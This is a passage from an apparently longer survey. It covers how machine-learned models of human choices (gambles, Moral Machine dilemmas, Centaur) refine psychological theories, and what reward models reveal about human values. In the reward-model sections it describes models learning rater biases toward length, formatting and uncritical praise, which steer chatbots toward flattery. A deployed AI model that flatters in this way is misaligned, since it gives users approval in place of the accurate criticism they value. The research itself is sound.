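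## Theories of risky choice and moral judgement drawn from behavioural models

Psychologists train networks to predict people's choices and use the predictions to improve explicit theories of how people choose. Often they compare the network's predictions with those of a simple theory and study the cases where the two disagree, without looking inside the network.

Comparing a theory with a trained network is useful because people choose inconsistently. Suppose a theory correctly predicts 75% of choices. The other 25% may follow a pattern that the theory misses, or they may be unpredictable, and we can't tell which from the theory's score alone. A flexible network trained on enough choices gives an estimate of how many choices can be predicted. If the network gets 80% right, the theory is missing something, but if it also gets 75% right, there may be little left to find.

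### Choices between gambles

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to choices between two gambles with known payoffs and probabilities. Its dataset had 9,831 pairs of gambles, compared with fewer than 300 in the largest earlier one.

The simplest theory is that people choose the gamble with the higher expected value, the sum of each payoff $x_i$ times its probability $p_i$. A person should then be indifferent between a certain $1 and a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of $100. Expected utility theory replaces the payoff with its subjective value $u(x_i)$. If $100 feels only 50 times as good as $1, the ticket is worth half as much as the certain dollar. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, also replaces the probability with a subjective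 weight $\pi(p_i)$. If the person also treats a 1% chance as 3%, the ticket is worth one and a half times as much as the dollar, and the person chooses it.

Researchers had proposed many formulas for $u$ and $\pi$. Peterson and colleagues let neural networks learn $u$ and $\pi$ from the data and kept the rest of each theory fixed, so that each network would find roughly the best theory of its kind. They also trained a network without these restrictions, which could use all the information about both gambles. The accuracy below is the share of problems in which the model favoured the same gamble as most participants.

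| Theory | Value of a gamble | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | $\sum_i u(x_i)\,p_i$ | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | $\sum_i u(x_i)\,\pi(p_i)$ | 82.3% |
| Unrestricted network | Any function of both gambles | 84.8% |
| Mixture of theories | Prospect theory with curves that vary between problems | 84.2% |

The learned curves resembled the ones people had proposed, with each extra dollar mattering less than the last, but predicted choices better than any of the handwritten formulas. The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. To find out what kind of dependence mattered, Peterson and colleagues trained more networks that limited which information could affect the curves. Most of the benefit came from letting the utility function $u$ depend on the payoffs in both gambles.

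Many of the problems where the older theories did worst compared with the unrestricted network were pairs in which every outcome of one gamble beat every outcome of the other, or in which a likely loss competed with a very uncertain gamble. This suggested that people use different strategies for different problems. The resulting theory, the mixture of theories, has two curves for payoffs and two for probabilities. One payoff curve treats gains and losses alike, and the other gives losses more weight. One probability curve is a straight line, and the other exaggerates small chances. When one gamble is better in every outcome, the theory replaces the curves with a fixed probability that people choose the worse one.

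The mixture predicted unseen problems about as well as the unrestricted network and needed less data. But it is only partly an explicit theory, because although anyone can plot its four curves, two small neural networks set how much of each to use for a given problem. Peterson and colleagues found that the highest payoff, the lowest payoff and the spread of payoffs best predict which payoff curve applies. This summary is helpful, but it isn't enough to work out the theory's prediction for a new pair of gambles.

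Larger datasets also changed how the older theories ranked. Cumulative prospect theory, the most popular modern version of prospect theory, beat the original on small datasets but did slightly worse on the full one. Peterson and colleagues suspect that a shortage of data has kept psychological theories simple. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) later collected over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games for *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, and a network again predicted the decisions better than the leading theories did.

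### Scientific regret minimization

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, turned the comparison between theory and network into a general procedure. They tried it on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a driverless car should kill when it could not avoid killing someone. In one dilemma, the car can stay in its lane and kill a girl, an old woman and a dog who are crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an infant, a woman and a dog who are crossing legally. The dataset has about 40 million decisions, and they used the 15.2 million in which the choice was between two groups of pedestrians.

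The usual way to improve a theory is to look at its largest errors. But if people's answers are $y = f(x) + \epsilon$, where $f(x)$ is the predictable part and $\epsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared error of a theory $g(x)$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - g(x))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big] + \sigma^2$$

With a very large number of different dilemmas, a theory's biggest errors will mostly be cases with unusually large noise. Scientific regret minimization therefore compares the theory with a network's predictions $\hat f(x)$ instead of the raw answers, so that the theorist considers only errors the theory could have avoided. This works better once the network's own errors are small compared with the noise. Nobody can measure that directly, so Agrawal and colleagues considered it enough that the network predicted better than the theory.

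The starting theory used by Agrawal and colleagues made its largest error on a dilemma where the car was heading towards four people, with a dog and three cats in the other lane. Of 649 participants, 99.4% apparently chose to kill the people, while the theory had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% chose to kill the people, so Agrawal and colleagues attributed the 99.4% result to noise.

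The researchers were surely right not to change the theory because of this result, but ordinary noise can't explain it. If the true share were 17%, the share among 649 independent people would almost never differ from that by more than five points by chance. More likely, something went wrong in the data, such as someone submitting the same answer hundreds of times. The network helped here because it predicts similar answers for similar dilemmas, but it would also smooth over a real exception if people treated one dilemma differently from those like it.

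### What the network added to the moral theory

The starting theory gave each side of the road a value,

$$v_{\text{side}} = \sum_i u_i\, l_i + \sum_m \lambda_m f_m$$

where $l_i$ is the number of characters of type $i$ on that side (a man, a girl, a dog and so on), $u_i$ is the weight of that type, $f_m$ records whether a moral principle applies, and $\lambda_m$ is the principle's strength. There were two principles, a penalty for a side that the car would have to swerve to save and a penalty for crossing illegally. The probability of saving the left side is

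$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{v_{\text{left}}}}{e^{v_{\text{left}}} + e^{v_{\text{right}}}}$$

Agrawal and colleagues improved it in four rounds.

| Round | Addition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Character weights and two principles | 75.6% |
| 1 | Humans or animals, young or old, more or fewer, female or male, fit or fat, high or low status | 76.0% |
| 2 | Pregnant women, doctors and finer age groups | 76.4% |
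| 3 | Combinations of two, such as a group comparison and a crossing signal | 76.4% |
| 4 | Combinations of three, such as a group comparison, a signal and the car's direction | 76.8% |
| Network | None | 76.8% |

In the first round, differences between the network's predictions and the theory's pointed to only two of the six comparisons, humans against animals and young against old. The other four came from the design of the Moral Machine, whose creators had deliberately varied all six.

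The gain was only 1.2 percentage points, but people disagree so much about these dilemmas that there was little room to improve. Even a table of the actual results for each dilemma predicts only 80.4% of individual decisions correctly. For some dilemmas the improvement was large. In one with 2,541 answers, the starting theory predicted that 70% of people would choose to kill the group on the left, but only 30% did. The theory had added the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally, and their sum outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal.

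A standard statistical method, which started with 1,562 features and discarded those that made no clear difference, reached only 75.8%. It considered combinations of at most three basic inputs, but "humans against animals" depends on nearly all the characters at once.

### One dilemma worked through

Suppose the car is heading towards a man, there is a dog in the other lane, and there is no crossing signal. In the final model, the man's side has the value

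$$\underbrace{0.339}_{\text{man}} - \underbrace{0.427}_{\text{swerving}} + \underbrace{1.034}_{\text{human v. animal}} + \underbrace{0.828}_{\text{car heading at human}} = 1.774$$

The dog's side is worth 0.333. The difference is 1.441, which gives an 81% chance that a participant saves the man. In the data, 79% did.

If the man is a criminal, his own weight falls to −0.093, and two further terms for choices between criminals and animals subtract 0.727 and 0.427. The criminal's side is then worth 0.145 less than the dog's, so the model predicts that 46% of people save him, compared with the 44% who actually did.

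The final model has about 210 weights, all of them public, but reading them separately can be very misleading. Comparing only the weights for a man (0.339) and a dog (0.333) would suggest that people value the two about equally, but the model has further terms for dilemmas between humans and animals. One, with a weight of 1.034, applies to all such dilemmas, another applies when the car is heading towards the humans, and a third applies when it is heading towards the animals. Every such dilemma falls under one of the last two terms, so the general term is redundant, and the effect could be divided differently among the three without changing the predictions. Only the totals can be interpreted. Without a signal, being human is worth about 1.86 extra when the car is heading towards the humans and 1.24 when it is heading towards the animals.

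### New participants

Agrawal and colleagues tested three of the effects in new experiments with 2,086 people, after publicly recording their predictions. When the choice was between a person and a dog, participants saved criminals less often than other people in all 18 comparisons, by 11 to 28 percentage points. When there was no signal and the car was heading towards a man, with a woman as the alternative, participants treated the man almost as though he were crossing illegally, but they gave a woman in the same position the benefit of the doubt.

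The third result is less clear. In the Moral Machine data, people were more lenient towards children crossing illegally when no adult was with them. When the car was heading towards a boy's side, they saved that side 64% of the time without an adult and 52% with one. Agrawal and colleagues report that the experiment confirmed this, but their supplementary table shows the opposite, with 64% saved without an adult and 71% with one. The table's column headings may be swapped.

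The size of the effects also changed. In the dilemma with the criminal and the dog, 68% of the new participants saved the criminal, compared with 44% in the original data. The new experiment used a different procedure and different people. So the finding that people protect criminals less seems fairly robust, but the model's weights describe the visitors to one website.

### Networks small enough to read

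In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) made their networks small enough to interpret, often with only one to four units, and examined their internal workings. A recurrent network processes events one at a time and carries a memory from each to the next.

In one task, a monkey repeatedly chooses between two options. One pays off 70% of the time and the other 30%, and at some point they swap without warning. The memory of a one-unit network amounts to a single number, the current preference:

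$$L = \log \frac{P(\text{option 1})}{P(\text{option 2})}$$

In each trial, the monkey picks one of two options and either gets a reward or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Four curves showing how $L$ changes after each outcome therefore describe the network's whole strategy.

Researchers can draw the same curves for existing theories. In a standard reinforcement learning model, which learns each option's value from its rewards, repeated failures bring the monkey back to indifference. An ideal reasoner who knew that the options swap would instead treat a failure of one as evidence for the other. The network trained on the monkey's choices looked more like the reinforcement learning model.

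Ji-An and colleagues extracted a new rule from a two-unit network. After an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen option drifted towards the value of the other option, whereas the usual models have it drift towards zero. They added this rule to a standard model, which then predicted the monkey's choices better than models with ordinary forgetting and nearly as well as the two-unit network.

The tiny networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to beat ordinary models, but the human experiments had only 150 to 200. To work with so little data, Ji-An and colleagues trained a large network on all the subjects, then distilled it into a small one for each person. The best networks for people had 5 to 20 units, too many to draw as a few curves, so the researchers had to summarise them with regressions.

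### Programs that language models write

Another approach is to search for readable theories directly. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly edit short programs that predict a subject's next choice, and an evolutionary search kept the better ones. The programs beat the best handwritten models for humans, rats and fruit flies. In a thread about the work, *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models of human and animal behavior?* (2025), Castro described them as on par with a recurrent network. But a later paper by an overlapping team, *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026), counts the earlier work among attempts that fell short of such networks.

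Kasenberg and colleagues' programs did match them, on average, across five datasets. But the winning programs were about 13 times as complex as the handwritten models, by a measure that counts operations and variables. The team therefore ran a second search for simpler programs that still predicted reasonably well. The simplest were about 60% as complex as the handwritten models, and nearly all the programs predicted better than those models.

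One dataset came from people who repeatedly chose among four keys, each worth between 1 and 100 points. Standard models adjust a key's value slightly after every reward. In the simplified programs, the latest reward replaces the chosen key's old value, while the other keys' values drift towards the recent average reward. A high reward on the last trial should therefore make people repeat their choice, but high rewards before that should make them switch, because those earlier rewards now only raise the values of the other keys. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern in the same dataset, which confirms that the program describes those choices but leaves open whether people behave this way in other tasks.

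A program that predicts well may still be a poor account of how people think. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) treats similar programs for repeated rock-paper-scissors as hypotheses, and studies the simplest ones that fit well instead of the most accurate. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) adds a filter that rejects implausible structures and a step that removes redundant parameters. That second step would have been useful for the Moral Machine model.

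*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also collects new evidence. Language-model agents propose rival theories, design experiments to tell them apart, recruit people online and revise the theories based on the results. The final theories made better predictions than the established ones the system started with, including in studies it had not used.

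### Centaur

Each network described so far learned one kind of task. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, wanted a single model for all of them. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a text record of more than 10 million choices from 160 psychological experiments. The result, Centaur, predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

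Critics accept Centaur's predictions but dispute that it is a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could be trained on almost any kind of data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that behaving like people does not establish that a model thinks like them. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

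*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises a more damaging possibility, that Centaur's predictions don't depend much on the tasks. There is some evidence for this, because Centaur still generally predicted better than the cognitive models when researchers removed crucial information about the task from the text. Centaur could do this by using a person's earlier answers. Someone who has pressed the left key five times in a row will probably press it again, whatever the experiment is about.

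The best defence of Centaur is that it can help people find a theory without being one. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects to the view of Centaur's creators that it has great potential for guiding cognitive theories, but they did try using it that way. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes how they repeatedly refined a readable model of one task until it predicted nearly as well as Centaur. This method is scientific regret minimization with a general network in place of one trained on a single dataset, and it doesn't require Centaur to think like a person.

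Theorists who compare a theory of risky choice with Centaur need to know what Centaur's predictions rely on. If the predictions rely partly on participants' habits, such as pressing the same key repeatedly, then a gap between Centaur and the theory may have nothing to do with risk. Changing how the theory treats risk to close such a gap would make the theory worse. Giving Centaur and the theory the same information, with participants' earlier answers either included for both or hidden from both, would avoid much of this problem.

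### Descriptions without a standard

All of these methods score a theory by how well it predicts what people do, so they cannot distinguish good choices from bad ones. The mixture of theories includes a fixed probability that people pick a gamble that is worse in every outcome. Almost anyone would call that choice a mistake, but including it makes the theory more accurate. Peterson and colleagues say their theory is descriptive and that it would take further human work to turn it into a normative theory, which specifies how people ought to choose.

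The moral model trained on Moral Machine data favours the fit over the fat and doctors over other people, and it sometimes favours a dog over a criminal, because the participants did. Removing those weights as unjust would make its predictions worse. Some participants might reject these preferences if they saw the pattern in their answers, while others would defend them. The model can't predict who would do which, because the data contain only one quick answer to each dilemma and no record of whether people stood by it. Anyone who wants to learn people's values from such data has to decide which choices express a value and which are errors, a problem that also affects reward models.

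## What reward models reveal about human values

A reward model is the part of a current AI system that comes closest to a learned account of what people want. To train one, a company shows raters a prompt with two answers and asks which is better. The reward model learns to give the chosen answers higher scores, and the company then trains its chatbot to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

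An explicit account drawn from a reward model could describe the scoring network, the raters' approvals or what people value. These descriptions often agree, because a clear and correct answer scores highly, pleases raters and gives people something they value. But if raters tend to pick the longer of two answers, a reward model trained on their choices will give long answers higher scores. "Longer is better" is then true of the network and of the raters' approvals, but not of what people value, since hardly anyone values length for its own sake.

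### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model. They remove the last step, which gives a probability for every possible next token, and put in one that computes a single number. In the notation of *reward-lens* (2026), a set of tools for inspecting reward models, the score is $r = w_r \cdot h + b_r$, where $h$ is the network's final activations and $w_r$ is one fixed direction. Training fits the scores to the raters' choices with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

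$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function that probes use to turn a number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. So if 73% of raters choose A over B, the network should score A about 1 point higher than B. If B also scores 1 point higher than C, the formula predicts that 88% of raters would choose A over C, but the actual share may differ.

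This formula uses only the differences between scores. Scores of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as scores of 105 and 104, so adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor which answer scores highest. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so the constant can differ from one prompt to the next. A poem that scores 4 is therefore not necessarily better than a recipe that scores 2.

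### Every word as an answer

One way to find out what a reward model favours is to have it score many answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten public reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens per model. In a small model built on Google's Gemma, the highest-scoring answers included several spellings of "love", "wonder" and "hope". The lowest-scoring answers were mostly slurs and words for violence, but they also included "pathologist".

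Christian and colleagues compared the models with people using data from a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of Wikipedia topics. The average rank correlation between a model and these people was 0.29, which means that the model and the people put about 65% of pairs in the same order (50% is chance). Two models typically agreed on about 78% of pairs. The models therefore share something they did not get from people's preferences, or at least not from the preferences of these people, who saw pictures and were not a representative sample. Models and people agreed especially poorly about the bottom of the list. People ranked the Holocaust last, and most models ranked it much higher.

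The website's users ranked "Black people" at about 200th out of more than 7,000 topics, while the models' average rank was 6,591st. Christian and colleagues suspect that training against harmful answers taught the models to avoid mentioning such groups. Consistent with this, their search over longer answers found "Jews" among the lowest-scoring answers for both the greatest thing ever and the worst. A network that represented a low opinion of a group would presumably give its name a high score as the worst thing ever. The models seem instead to penalise the word itself, which is a different bias but still a harmful one. More generally, a reward model scores how suitable a text is as an answer, not how good the thing it names is.

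### Love and freedom

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "freedom", or with communion, such as "love" and "family". When ranking answers to questions about the greatest thing ever, reward models built on Meta's Llama placed agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did.

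The developers of these models might have used different data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, built on Llama and Gemma, with the same comparisons and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then persisted. In further runs with different amounts of data, the two became close only after about 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both after that many.

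They also traced the gap to the language models themselves. Any two language models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ define a reward that would turn the first into the second:

$$r(x,y) = c(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\beta$ sets the scale, and $c(x)$ is a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect how its answers compare. The researchers computed this reward for turning a small Gemma model into a small Llama model, after adjusting it to ignore tokens that neither model would ever produce. "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" came second to last, just above a formatting mark.

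The raters can't be responsible for a difference between two reward models trained on the same comparisons. Someone who inspected only a Llama reward model might report that people value freedom most. People wrote the text that both language models learned from, so a model's bias may reflect some people's values, but the comparisons don't show whose.

All of this work treats the reward model as a black box. Research on its internals is at an early stage, and *reward-lens* calls mechanistic evaluation of reward models "almost non-existent". *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes an early attempt to find the features that most raise or lower the score of a model with 7 billion weights. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) goes further by building the reward model from such features. One feature associated with higher human approval responds to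 ethical considerations such as privacy and respect.

### Preferences written as principles

Researchers can also skip the reward model and describe the comparisons directly. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, compress them into a short list of written principles. The name comes from constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers by principles that people have written. Their method runs the other way in five steps:

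1. A language model reads each comparison and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to all the comparisons.
5. The program keeps the principles that best reproduce the raters' choices.

To test the list, a language model uses it to predict choices that played no part in writing it.

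The method often recovered the rules behind artificial data, such as preferring cats to dogs. Results on real data are harder to interpret, because language models can already roughly predict what raters like. GPT-4o predicted the choices in the AlpacaEval dataset about as well without any principles as with them. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the labels, so that the answer raters had rejected counted as the preferred one. Without principles, GPT-4o matched only 27% of the reversed labels. It matched 66% when given principles derived from 65 reversed comparisons.

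So the principles contain enough information to override the model's default preferences, but they may not contain much detail. If GPT-4o disagreed with 73% of the reversed labels, the single principle "choose the answer you like less" would have scored about 73%.

Findeis and colleagues also used the method to look for biases in about 13,000 comparisons. One principle was to select the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". Where it applied, it matched 57% of raters' choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, and 58% in PRISM, a dataset from raters in 75 countries. The language model marked the principle as relevant to 97% of the pairs, so it was probably just picking the longer answer almost every time. Longer answers often contain more information, and raters who want information will often choose them even if they dislike padding.

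Findeis and colleagues note that their principles are only correlated with the choices, and that very different lists may fit equally well. A list with the principle "prefer detailed answers" would predict nearly the same choices as one with "prefer long answers", though only the first principle sounds like a value.

### Features of the feedback

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns with sparse autoencoders. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted one answer's list from the other's, and trained an autoencoder on the differences. It had 32 features per dataset, with about four active for any pair. A language model named each feature from examples. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred when the two answers were equally long.

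On average across seven datasets, the features predicted choices with an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data, so they captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Some raters had also explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60% of these explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

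| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertain or evasive instead of direct | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
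| Community Alignment | Optimistic, leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Stresses sustainability | −34 |

These statements describe what raters approved of, which sometimes differs from what they value. The raters in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, strongly disfavoured answers that stressed sustainability. Yet 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so indifference to the environment is an unlikely explanation. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the questions. A reward model could still learn to give lower scores to answers that stress sustainability even where it is relevant, such as in answers about where to build a power station.

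The feature for optimism without criticism is close to flattery. Someone who shows a chatbot a business plan may well pick the answer that praises it, though they would rather hear about a fatal flaw before investing their savings. A reward model trained on such choices would correctly predict their approval but steer the chatbot away from what they value. Reddit users, by contrast, favoured answers that took a critical stance, so what people approve of also depends on who is asking and where.

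An explicit account of what voters prefer lets people change what a reward model learns. On Chatbot Arena, many of the refused requests were for harmful content, and voters usually chose the answer that supplied it. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test, on which guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and its other abilities did not suffer. This is good evidence that the feature matters, because changing the data had the predicted effect on the network. The researchers had to rely on their own judgement to overrule the voters, because nothing in the comparisons marked those 1,000 choices as mistakes.

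An analysis can find only the preferences that the answers gave raters a chance to express. If both answers to every question take a secular view, for example, the raters' choices don't show how they feel about religion. The answers in PRISM differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Those in Community Alignment differ more in content, because they came from a language model that was asked for answers with diverse values.

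### One score for everyone

Most reward models learn a single preference function for everyone, as *Beyond Routing Weights* (2026) notes. If half the raters like jokes and half dislike them, such a model may score responses as if jokes didn't matter, even though they matter to every rater.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tried to separate what raters share from what is particular to each of them. They scored an answer for rater $u$ as

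$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

where $e(x,y)$ is the activations of an existing reward model, $V$ is a small set of directions in them, $\bar w$ is how much everyone cares about each direction, and $\delta_u$ is how rater $u$ differs. On Community Alignment, the shared part predicted new choices with about 67% accuracy, compared with 64% for the original reward model. Adding the personal parts changed this by less than 0.1 points. PRISM showed no reliable benefit either.

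The method does work when raters have strong tastes. On artificial raters with built-in tastes, a rater's own direction beat another rater's by 40 points. But Movva and colleagues did find personal differences in Community Alignment. They estimated that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists, unlike the majority, and accounting for this one taste raised the AUC by up to 1.1 points. Individual tastes are most likely real but weak, so a method has to test for specific ones to detect them.

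The shared part was hard to name. Eldagla and colleagues compared it with directions for eleven concepts, derived from texts that a language model wrote to illustrate each concept. When a different language model wrote the texts, the concept directions moved by more than the alignments they were trying to measure. They therefore can't reliably describe the direction they found, although it predicts what people approve of.

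### Tea and coffee

Better data and tools would help with many of these problems, but not with telling people's values from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't determine what someone wants from behaviour alone, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

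They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. Suppose someone who can have tea or coffee always picks tea. At least three explanations fit:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
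| Tea | Takes the drink they want more | Tea |
| Coffee | Takes the drink they want less | Tea |
| Neither more than the other | Takes tea whatever they want | Tea |

The same trick works for any behaviour and any reward function, because one can always invent a planner that turns that reward into that behaviour. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, since both explanations already predict everything they will do. Unlike the constant in a reward model, this ambiguity is harmful, because a helpful machine that believed the second explanation would bring coffee.

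Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the first explanation, even though "wants coffee but always chooses wrongly" sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Turning the first explanation into the second requires reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner seek the lowest value instead of the highest. These changes add only two minus signs, so the two programs are almost the same length.

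The third kind of explanation, "does exactly this, and wants nothing", does even better for a real person. Any planner and reward function that fit must together contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. This explanation contains hardly anything else, so it is close to the shortest possible. A sensible account must also specify which of the person's choices were mistakes and how large each bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that this makes the sensible account longer, and they present the claim as a conjecture. The result about the minus signs doesn't depend on it.

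Reward models have the same ambiguity. If $s = -r$, the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing A over B becomes $\sigma(s(B) - s(A))$, which describes raters who want high values of $s$ but tend to choose the answer with less of it. Each comparison has the same probability under both versions. Developers rule out the second by assuming that people usually choose what they prefer and make only random errors. But a preference for padding or praise isn't random, so the reward model learns it as part of what people want.

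### Adding assumptions or evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning what people want. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for a minimal set that would let a machine infer the rest from data. Earlier researchers had built particular biases into their models, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and inferred people's preferences together with the strength of the bias.

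Ruling out the coffee explanation takes only a weak assumption, for instance that people usually get what they want when the choice is easy. The harder cases look more like this:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B) + \gamma(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is an answer's length and $\gamma$ is how strongly length sways the raters. We can treat the length term as a bias and leave it out of the reward, or treat it as something raters want and include it, and the predictions are identical either way. Movva and colleagues control for length in much this way to see what else matters, but whether to leave length out of an account of people's values is a judgement about people. We have to make the same judgement about the preferences in the Moral Machine data, and about praise, since some people who ask about their business plan do want encouragement.

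Another reply is to use evidence other than choices. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win money and think her hand is better, judging by the cards. Or she may want to please Bob by losing and think his hand is better, judging by his confident manner. Her call is consistent with both explanations. If Alice were a program, anyone could read the code and see whether it checks the cards or Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when it expects to win or to lose.

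This argument favors looking inside the program, and it supports the wider hope of learning about values by extraction. But as Armstrong and Mindermann caution, this works only if the parts of the program represent what they appear to represent. A variable called "probability of winning" might track something else. Human brains have no labelled variables, and a reward model predicts raters' judgments but is not the process that produces them in the raters' brains.

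A simpler way to get evidence is to ask people what they wanted. If someone says "I meant to order coffee", that gives us good reason to favour the second explanation. Speech is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too, and we still have to assume that people are mostly honest and know their own minds. Those assumptions are reasonable for someone ordering coffee but weaker for raters, who may not know that length or flattery swayed them.

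### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *The Pointers Problem* that even if we had the right score for every answer, we would still lack an account of values, because people value things in the world as they conceive of them, not the evidence they see.

In his main example, an AI learns what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide in a country that gets little attention. The person would hate that world, but the pictures don't show the killing, so they rank it as high as a peaceful one. But they rank worlds low when the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The AI concludes that people want genocides to stay out of the news.

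Wentworth makes the problem precise with an idealised person who has no biases. This person has a world model $M$ with variables $X$ for things such as trees, friends and other people's happiness. They can't observe most of these directly and have to infer them. They choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(X) \mid a, M\big]$$

where $u$ is how much they value each state of affairs. Behaviour depends only on this expectation, which is the person's estimate. But what they care about is $u(X)$ itself. They want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy. Behaviour also tells us nothing about parts of $u$ that no choice of theirs affects, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls a related difficulty the value generalization problem: people care about much more than their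 actions can show, so a machine has to predict the rest from a limited sample.

Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't solve the problem. They would have to foresee everything each action leads to, and some actions may not fit their world model at all. Wentworth's example is a premodern thinker trying to judge genetic engineering.

A rater who reads two answers to a medical question wants the patient to recover but can judge only which advice looks sound. The reward model therefore learns to give high scores to advice that looks sound to raters. The feature for privacy and respect in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* has the same limitation. It responds to text about privacy, and a company that sells its customers' data can still write well about privacy.

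A usable account of values therefore needs the concepts that people's values are about, some way to tell what each concept refers to in the world, and the weight people give it. A reward model provides at best a version of the weights, attached to features of text. The language model inside it probably has many of the concepts too, although nobody has shown that they refer to the same things as ours. This seems likely for "tree", because trees form a pattern that would help almost any observer make predictions. Research on natural abstractions develops this idea. Other concepts refer to nothing. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts, and we couldn't answer that from a reward model's scores, however accurate they were.

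## Goals, planning and world models recovered from trained agents

Unlike reward models, which only score answers, trained agents take actions, and some reach their goals so reliably that they seem to plan ahead and know how their surroundings work. Some researchers have searched a few small agents for plans, goals and world models. Others have tried to prove what any capable agent must contain.

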